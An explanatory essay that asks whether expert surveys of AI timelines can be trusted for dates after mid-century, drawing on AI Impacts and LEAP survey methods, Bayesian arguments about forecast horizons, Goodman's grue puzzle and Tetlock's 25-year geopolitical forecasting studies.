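# Can expert forecasts of AI be trusted beyond the next few decades?

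## What expert surveys say about AI after mid-century

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI first reaches a stated level of ability. The level is usually some version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about their timelines since at least 2009. News stories mostly quote the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In the large surveys, however, a big share of the probability lies in the tail, the part of the timeline after about 2065. A government planning pensions needs to know whether a world without AGI in 2080 is likely enough to prepare for, which it cannot learn from the median alone.

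Trusting a forecast means believing that it is calibrated and that it tells us more than a crude guess would. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. For AI, the crude guess might be "the same small chance every year", and experts earn trust to the extent that they do better than that. Nobody can run either test on a forecast about 2080 for decades, because the forecast horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) is too long, but anyone can already examine where the numbers come from.

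### The figures and the questions behind them

The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four times. In October 2023 it drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues during the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines the two milestones relevant here. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such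 as sitting on a jury.

An aggregate forecast combines many people's answers into one, usually by taking their mean or median. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 10% in 2037 but did not reach 50% until 2116.

AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2098. The team sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses.

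| Answers from | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has only moved earlier. The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023.

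The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens.

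The median expert answered 80%. Assuming the event happens before 2100, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

The condition is easy to lose sight of. Multiplying through by 0.80 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% mark falls in the late 2050s and not in 2050. The share after 2065, or never, is

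0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.40.

Half of that 40% is the chance that AGI arrives between 2065 and 2100, and the other half is the chance that it arrives later or never. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. A panelist who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century probably also expects it sooner than one who gives it 50%, so few individual panelists may hold exactly these probabilities.

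The event being forecast is also a vote by the panel, so the 20% on "not before 2100" includes cases in which the system exists but half the panel will not call it AGI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises how the institute reported a neighbouring question. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, and the institute presented those percentages as probabilities. The AGI question avoids that mistake because it asks for a probability, but it still asks about the panel's future opinion.

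### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three numbers per milestone, and the published curve comes from processing those numbers in several steps.

1. The survey team split respondents at random. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and answered with the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received three dates and answered with probabilities. For HLMI the dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which from 2023 means 2033, 2043 and 2063. For FAOL they were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the last was 2073.
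2. For each person the analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. A program picked the pair that made the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible.
3. They averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives to arrival by year t, the aggregate is F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t), and the headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 0.5. For HLMI n was 1,714 and for FAOL it was 774.

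Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023.

| What respondents gave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely (medians) | 5, 20, 50 | 40, 70, 100 |
| Chance within 10 and 20 years (medians) | 10%, 30% | 0%, 2% |
| Chance by the last date offered, median | 50% by 2063 | 10% by 2073 |
| Chance by the last date offered, mean | 54.6% by 2063 | 24.7% by 2073 |

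The last two rows show how little data supports the tail in the half of the sample that received dates. These respondents gave no number for any year after 2063 (HLMI) or 2073 (FAOL). On average, they left about 45% of the HLMI probability and 75% of the FAOL probability beyond the last date, and the gamma formula was used to spread it over later years.

The half of respondents who were given probabilities did look further ahead. Their 90% answers are evidence about the tail, and for FAOL, at least 15% of them answered 500 years or more. But the 90% answer is also one that the fitting procedure tends to miss. A gamma curve can pass through two chosen points but generally not three, and Adamczewski found that in the worst fits it matched two answers and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted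 curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Fitting gamma curves to respondents' answers mostly doesn't distort the aggregate. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, or with other standard families, the combined result hardly changed. This is good evidence that the published dates don't depend much on the choice of formula. It is weaker evidence about the tail, because each of these curves smoothly extends the same three answers, and none can recover an opinion that nobody asked for. A gamma curve also can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never comes, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. Some respondents may have typed enormous numbers to mean "never". The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was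 50.

The method of combining individual forecasts can greatly change the result. Suppose that six out of ten forecasters are sure that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2050, and four are sure that it will not arrive before 2300. The mean curve stays at 60% from 2050 to 2300, while the median curve reaches 100% in 2050. Neither curve shows how divided the group is. Adamczewski found a somewhat similar split in the real answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. With the published method of averaging, his FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (Grace and colleagues give 2116) and 80% in 2843. When he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and took medians, the curve reached the same three levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103. He has very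 low confidence that the median is the better choice. The analyst's decisions account for much of the 740-year gap between the two 80% dates.

The flatness of the curve also helps explain why the FAOL median changes so much between surveys. The curve rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, then by an average of 0.04 points a year until 2843. A small change in people's probabilities can therefore greatly shift the year it reaches 50%, so the 48-year drop in the median between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a fairly modest change in opinion.

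### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or very soon after it. Respondents in 2023 put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the survey team has said after each recent round that it does not know why.

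One possible explanation for the gap is that respondents were instructed to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" only for the HLMI question. The HLMI curve is therefore a conditional forecast, and a reader who thinks a war or some other catastrophe could halt research has to push the dates later to get an unconditional one. But this assumption cannot account for the whole gap. The chance of full automation by a given year is at least the chance given undisrupted science multiplied by the chance that science stays undisrupted. If the two milestones are the same event, the median answers (50% for HLMI by 2063, 10% for FAOL by 2073) imply that science has at most a 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% chance of getting through the next fifty years without major disruption. The mean answers imply at most 45%. It is hard to believe that the typical machine learning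 researcher thinks disruption is that likely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, offers further guesses. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through concrete cases may have made people more cautious. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. That last misreading is clearly possible, since a review of the field by specialists, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

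A second framing effect comes from the question format. In 2023, respondents were randomly assigned either to receive dates and estimate the probability of HLMI by each, or to receive probabilities and estimate the dates. The first group put the 50% point 34 years away, at about 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, at about 2040. The team gives the two formats equal weight and does not claim to know which is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 is a compromise between the two groups' answers.

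The question's wording matters more for forecasts of later decades than for the near future. Experts put most of the probability before 2065 when asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but after 2065 when asked about full automation of labor (FAOL). Readers seldom see the FAOL result. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

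### Whether the experts agree

AI researchers disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive, although their aggregate forecast is 2047. For the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. For 40 years, the range was 10% to 95%. AI Impacts noted in its summary of the results that individuals "disagreed a lot". Casual readers of the published charts can miss this, because the narrow band around the 2023 curve shows how precisely the large sample estimates the average, not how much individual forecasts vary. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole plot.

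The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When the team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

Some of the disagreement looks unrelated to evidence about AI. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, though they publish at the same conferences. Some of it probably comes from different ideas of what counts as AGI. In an online Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is too small to estimate these percentages precisely, but researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists will also disagree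 about its date.

A 40% tail could mean that every expert is about 40% unsure, or that a large minority is confident that AGI is far off while the others expect it soon. The medians from LEAP are compatible with either reading. If the tail is mostly shared uncertainty, it describes how much the field collectively doesn't know. If it is mostly a confident minority, its size depends on how many such people answered the survey, and the useful next step is to find out whether their reasons are good.

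Grace and colleagues accept that the individual forecasts are too scattered for many of them to be close to the truth, but point out that averages of noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors are independent and fall on both sides of the right answer, and a survey cannot show that they do.

### Whether building AI qualifies people to date it

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a more basic doubt in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021). He argued that no field of experts is devoted to predicting when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasts of it neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one. Machine learning researchers are experts in making systems work, but predicting when HLMI will arrive also requires views about investment, hardware, regulation and the history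 of technology, and their training does not include checking those views against outcomes.

The survey largely supports him. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Specialists in the question have not converged on a method. Grace and colleagues list model-based estimates with median years ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000. The earliest comes from a model that compares AI training with the computation done by brains and evolution, and the latest from one based on the rate of past insights. In the 2026 review of the field, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in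 the 2030s.

There is still a good case for listening to the researchers. They know which problems have proved hard and which have become tractable, and they have watched the pace of progress up close. A government that ignores them will still act on somebody's guess about AI, most likely that of someone who knows less. The survey is also careful. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach at the chosen venues, kept the invitation vague and paid people to take part. In 2023, 15% of those invited responded, a normal rate for a mailing of that size, and 95% of those who responded finished. A known weakness is that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from.

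Respondents probably know more about some of these questions than others, though. Grace and colleagues also asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own specialty had covered since they joined it, a question close to their daily work. Extending those rates linearly gives a median of 19 years until human level in the respondent's own area. The direct question about HLMI gave 24 years, and the one about all occupations gave 93. The first two estimates, which stay closer to what researchers have seen for themselves, roughly agree. Most of the probability after 2065 comes from the question about all occupations, which is furthest from their experience.

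## Whether accuracy over decades implies accuracy over centuries

People who rely on the tail of an expert timeline have to argue from how well experts forecast over shorter horizons. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI experts forecast accurately over decades.
2. Whatever makes them accurate does not depend on the forecast horizon.
3. Therefore, AI experts forecast accurately over centuries.

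Premise 1 is itself doubtful. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites one count in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. But even if experts' forecasts proved perfect up to 2046, we would still need premise 2 to infer much about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2150.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses accuracy over a single decade to help choose between forecasts for the next century. Specialists give higher probabilities of a biological catastrophe over that century than superforecasters do. The author prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because some specialists seem to have overestimated the number of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts gave probabilities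 of attacks by various groups in that period. The midpoints of their answers add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently one happened.

If attacks are rare and independent, a forecaster who expected 2.75 of them gave a probability of about 18% to exactly one occurring, while a forecaster who expected one gave it about 37%. The single attack that occurred therefore favours the lower forecast for that decade by roughly two to one. This is evidence about the 2090s only if whatever made the specialists too pessimistic about the 2010s will still apply then, which is premise 2. The author calls the evidence on track records scant.

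### What goes into a good record

Some habits that make forecasters accurate, such as starting from past frequencies and admitting uncertainty, probably help whether the forecast is about 2030 or 2130. Technology may also be regular enough to project. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, argues that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. It adds that the milestones respondents expected within a decade would show which individual experts are reliable.

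Other sources of forecasting accuracy weaken over longer periods. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change can produce accurate forecasts over three years, but it will work badly over a century.

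Forecasters also don't expect to see how their forecasts for a date like 2150 turn out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament's strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence on their own side when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If so, short-range forecasts stay sensible partly because forecasters expect to be scored, and long-range forecasts lack that check.

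### Two views that agree until 2046

The main objection to premise 2 would hold even for forecasters without these weaknesses. Suppose the experts today think there is a 70% chance that AI research effort continues indefinitely (view A) and a 30% chance that it continues until 2060 and then fades, perhaps because funding runs out (view B). Both views give every event up to 2046 the same probability.

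Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival views it can be written as

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

P(A | E) is the probability of A given the evidence E, and P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. Here E is everything that happens between now and 2046, including every forecast the experts get right. E is equally likely under both views, so the ratio is 1 and a 70/30 split stays at 70/30. If E had been twice as likely under A, the odds would have gone from 0.70/0.30 to 1.40/0.30, a split of about 82/18.

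Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2046 and has a 2% chance of arriving in each later year for as long as research effort lasts. On view B, the chance drops to zero after 2060.

| Chance, as of 2046, that AGI arrives | On view A | On view B | With a 70/30 split | With an 82/18 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2060 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| by 2300 | 99% | 25% | 77% | 86% |

The forecast for 2060 is the same whether A or B is true, but the forecast for 2300 depends mostly on the split between them, which twenty years of accurate forecasts have not tested. If B is true, the experts can be right about everything for decades and still be badly wrong about the tail.

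The experts' success is evidence against people who expected events to go otherwise. Suppose a third view, C, is that progress stalls in the 2030s, and we start with 42% on A, 18% on B and 40% on C. If the events of the twenty years are four times as likely under A or B as under C, the probabilities become 60%, 26% and 14%. Confidence in the forecast for 2300 should rise along with confidence in A. But A and B have grown in the same proportion, so the split between them is still 70/30. A good record therefore lowers the probability of views that were wrong about the near term, but it doesn't help us choose among the rest.

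### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty with a puzzle in the mid-twentieth century. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date, say 2060, and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but only the second implies that emeralds will be blue in 2061.

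Sober's *No Model, No Inference* applies Bayes' rule to the puzzle. Both generalisations entail that the emeralds examined so far are green, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If one generalisation ends up more probable than the other, it must therefore have been more probable at the start.

Sober also shows that evidence can support a general claim without supporting the next prediction. If two draws from an urn are equally likely to be green-green, green-red, red-green or red-red, a green ball on the first draw raises the probability that both are green from 25% to 50%, but the probability that the second is green stays at 50%. Similarly, each decade of accurate forecasts can make it more probable that experts will be right for the whole century, if only because fewer decades remain in which they could fail, but that alone is no reason to expect them to be more accurate in the next decade.

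An obvious objection is that this argument would also cast doubt on predictions nobody should doubt, such as that gravity will still work next week. Sober replies that people never infer the future from the past alone. They expect emeralds to stay green because they believe emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. He also rejects two other reasons for preferring "green". The first is that it is simpler, but he thinks simplicity counts only where some fact about the world makes the simpler hypothesis more probable. The second is Goodman's own, that "green" has a long history of use in predictions. Sober argues that this history describes only the past, so it cannot establish what will happen next.

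A person who puts 70% on view A needs a reason to do with money, institutions or the technology. As with the two shortcuts, it isn't enough to say that continued research is the simpler assumption or that forecasters have always made it. View B also deserves more attention than grue does, because chemistry gives us strong grounds to dismiss blue emeralds in 2061, but we have no comparable assurance that people will still be paying for AI research then.

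### Forecasters whom near events barely separate

Real disagreements about AI look somewhat like the one between A and B. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their opinions about 2100. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

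One of the best questions in the study was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should on average shrink the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. People often argue about near-term economic effects and advances in AI capability, but the economic effects and many of the advances did not separate the groups well. The numbers come from 22 people and concern catastrophe, not the date of AGI, so they only suggest how little near-term evidence might separate rival timelines. The institute leaves open how far a group that turns out to be right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

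The larger 2022 tournament allows a rougher check. If short-range skill carried over to the long range, one might expect the participants with the best scores to lean towards a particular view of the risks by 2100. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and views of these risks, none of them statistically significant. Short-range accuracy is therefore not currently a guide to which long-range view to adopt, though the accurate forecasters could still be right about 2100. With only 38 questions resolved and small differences in skill among the participants, the analysis could also have missed a modest relationship.

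### When accuracy does carry over

Accuracy over decades carries over to centuries when the same stable mechanism produces the events in both periods and forecasters have good reason to think it does. For example, astronomers predict eclipses from the motions of the Earth and Moon under gravity, and the same mechanics will operate in 2300. A correct prediction of an eclipse last year is therefore good evidence that a prediction for one centuries away will be correct too. For eclipses, accuracy over decades very nearly implies accuracy over centuries.

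Demographers can forecast the number of 40-year-olds in 2060 by counting people who are already alive and allowing for deaths and migration. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high. But hardly anyone who will be alive in 2150 has been born yet, and their number will depend on decisions by parents who are also not yet born. Accuracy over 25 years is therefore a much better test of how a forecast handles the ageing of existing people than of its assumptions about future family size.

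Some processes are hard to predict even in the short term. Muehlhauser gives the example of which party will hold power in an established democracy, which changes so often that it is already difficult to forecast one or two elections ahead.

AI progress has some regular trends, but they continue only if people keep funding laboratories, building chips and finding new methods when the old ones stop working. A change of regime happens when different causes replace the ones behind a trend. If the chance of such a change were 1% a year, it would be about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. On that assumption, a good forecasting record up to 2046 would be a fairly safe guide to 2056 but a poor one to 2146. Premise 2 therefore gets weaker as forecasts extend further ahead, though nobody knows the true yearly chance of a change.

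*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) proposes measuring how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. Researchers would build a model that predicts a forecaster's accuracy from the forecast horizon and other factors, then apply it to forecasts that haven't resolved. This would be useful, but the resulting curve would depend on which questions were included. Questions about national borders would give a much flatter curve than questions about elections. Anyone who extends the curve from 20 years to 200 also has to assume that accuracy keeps declining in the same way, which can't be tested with data that stops at year 20.

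### Forecasting whether, without forecasting when

In the experts' defense, a distant question can be easier than a near one. A forecaster can predict that AGI will arrive by 2300 without knowing the year, the company or the method. *Forecasting AI Progress* makes the same point with a political example, that it is easier to predict whether the United States will still be a nation in ten years than whether a named senator will be its president.

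*Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (World Economic Forum, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which 90% of respondents expected human-level AI within a hundred years, though they differed over the date. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed even more closely about powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median chance of its arriving by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

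Vague definitions are also a bigger problem for forecasts of exact dates than for forecasts with distant deadlines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that even after AI has crossed the threshold, people might struggle to name the year it happened. That uncertainty could ruin a forecast of "2047" but would barely affect one of "by 2300".

So it is reasonable to trust the experts more on whether AGI arrives this century than on how the probability divides among the decades. But a forecast that something happens eventually still depends on the process continuing, and the two imaginary views of research effort differ most on this kind of question. Both put the probability at 25% for 2060, but for 2300 one puts it at 99% and the other at 25%. Forecasters can also be right about easy questions without having any skill, as in Muehlhauser's example of predicting that world population will exceed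 five billion in ten years. And a confident forecast for 2300 is little help to anyone planning for 2080.

### Near events that bear on the far future

Some events before 2046 might help us tell view A from view B, although the example assumed that none could. If AI systems took over most of the work of AI research, progress would depend less on how many people choose to do it, and a long fade after 2060 would look less likely. Suppose AI systems have a 60% chance of taking over this work by 2046 on view A and a 30% chance on view B. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the 70/30 split between A and B moves to 82/18. If they don't, the split moves to 57/43.

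Small differences can also add up. If each year's events were only 3.5% more likely under A than under B, whatever had happened before, twenty such years would double the odds of A over B. Probably few long-range views imply nothing about the next two decades.

The 2023 collaboration offers some support. At least half of each group had a question about 2030 whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. The institute illustrates this with someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event that has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to about 6% if the event occurred and raise it to about 30% if it didn't. But the two groups mostly found different questions informative, so a result that changes one group's forecasts may not change the other's.

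This reply is good, but it doesn't show that an expert's good short-range record is a reason to trust their long-range forecasts. When AI automates AI research, the event itself is the evidence, and it should change the opinion of someone who didn't predict it as much as that of the expert who did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive, but finding them is more useful for judging the tail than counting how many short-range questions an expert got right.

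### Where doubt about the experts leads

The objection doesn't justify replacing the tail of the experts' forecasts with someone else's. Superforecasters have records mostly over a year or so, and people who extrapolate computing trends also have only decades of data. An outsider who is sure that AGI will come by 2040, or that it will never come, usually has no record. In the example with the two views, evidence that fits both equally well leaves the split at 70/30, with B still the less likely view.

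Forecasters still need a basis for that starting split, and the researchers' closeness to the work remains a reason to consult them. Grace and colleagues recommend using their survey alongside hardware trends, measured progress in AI, economic analysis and the opinions of forecasting specialists. But if forecasts from several of those sources are based on the assumption that research effort continues, their agreement about 2150 adds little support for that assumption.

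## How long-range forecasts have turned out

A few researchers have compared forecasts made decades ago with what happened. Most of these forecasts were about world politics or technology in general, and few were about AI. Anyone who relies on a forecast for 2080 has to assume that experts can predict events 20 or 30 years ahead, and these comparisons are still the closest available test of that assumption.

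### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from people who studied world politics in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could check even the 25-year forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Some participants specialised in the topic they were forecasting, and the rest were highly educated generalists. In each year they judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. In 1997 they also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, whether by secession, war or negotiation.

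The researchers graded each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, a forecaster expects her lowest score when she reports the probability she believes.

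Most of the events never happened, so a forecaster with no insight could score well below 0.25 by giving everything a low probability. Tetlock and colleagues therefore added a harder standard, an imaginary forecaster whose probability for every event equals how often such events turned out to occur. Over 25 years, that frequency was 12% for the nuclear questions and 23% for the border questions, though nobody could have known this in advance.

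| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Across all three horizons, specialists on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries) averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for generalists. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

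Tetlock and colleagues estimate that error also grew faster on borders than on proliferation, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Between 5 and 25 years, the error from a baseline of always forecasting the true frequency rose by 0.08 on both topics, so the difference isn't explained by border questions becoming harder more quickly. Over the same span, all forecasters' error on borders rose by 0.09, while the specialists' error on proliferation rose by only 0.03. On borders, forecasters' error was a third lower than the baseline's at five years, but little more than a tenth lower at 25. The proliferation specialists' error at 25 years was still half the baseline's.

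The specialists' advantage came from telling countries apart. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues list the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave probabilities of 71% to 75% for Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that went on to test nuclear weapons and declare themselves nuclear powers, while generalists gave 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than generalists for Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). In a randomly chosen pair of cases, one that came true and one that didn't, the chance that specialists had given the higher probability to the one that came true was 98% for five-year forecasts and still 97% for 25-year ones. For forecasts about borders, that figure fell from 86% to 75%.

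Experts can forecast some things well over 25 years, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. The 1988 sample had 13 people, four of them proliferation specialists. The 1997 sample had 34, including eleven specialists on proliferation and nine on borders. Participants covered about one country a minute, using a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and they concede that the apparent predictability came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

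The number of separate events is small too. If each horizon counts as its own question, the event happened in 10 of the 126 nuclear questions, and Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of those. Statistical tests that treat all 126 as independent therefore overstate the evidence. But the specialists' lead doesn't depend on one lucky outcome. They had given Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear, and their lead grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had done so. The lead shrank but remained when the researchers also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons.

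### Why specialists did better on bombs than on borders

Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Nuclear proliferation fits this description. A country needs certain materials and skills, leaders who want a bomb, and some way of withstanding the pressure to stop. Borders, by contrast, change for reasons peculiar to each place, and few people can be experts on separatism in Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada. Poast (2023), commenting on the same results in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, finds the forecasting good but thinks that expertise "appears overrated".

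It isn't obvious which of the two topics AGI resembles. Building it is an engineering problem, like building a bomb, and AI researchers know more than outsiders about the engineering. But several states already had nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists knew what a successful programme looked like and could check how far each country had got. No laboratory has yet built AGI, and there is no agreed route to it, so forecasters can't check a laboratory's progress in the same way. This probably makes a difference to 25-year forecasts.

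In the study, averaging the participants' answers improved accuracy at every horizon and helped most at 25 years, which is some encouragement for people who rely on surveys. Tetlock and colleagues think it helped most at 25 years because forecasts that far ahead differ mostly through random error, which an average removes. They also found that forecasters tended to raise their probabilities too slowly as the period lengthened. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, it has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher gave lower probabilities for the later dates than a constant risk would imply. They may have expected the risk to fall, or they may have stuck too closely to their first number.

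### Reaching for fifty and a hundred years

Tetlock and colleagues extended their results beyond 25 years by fitting the curve

Brier(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where t is the number of years ahead and the data determine α and β. According to the fitted curves, border forecasts do no better than answering 50% to everything from just after year 50. The proliferation specialists still comfortably beat that standard at year 100.

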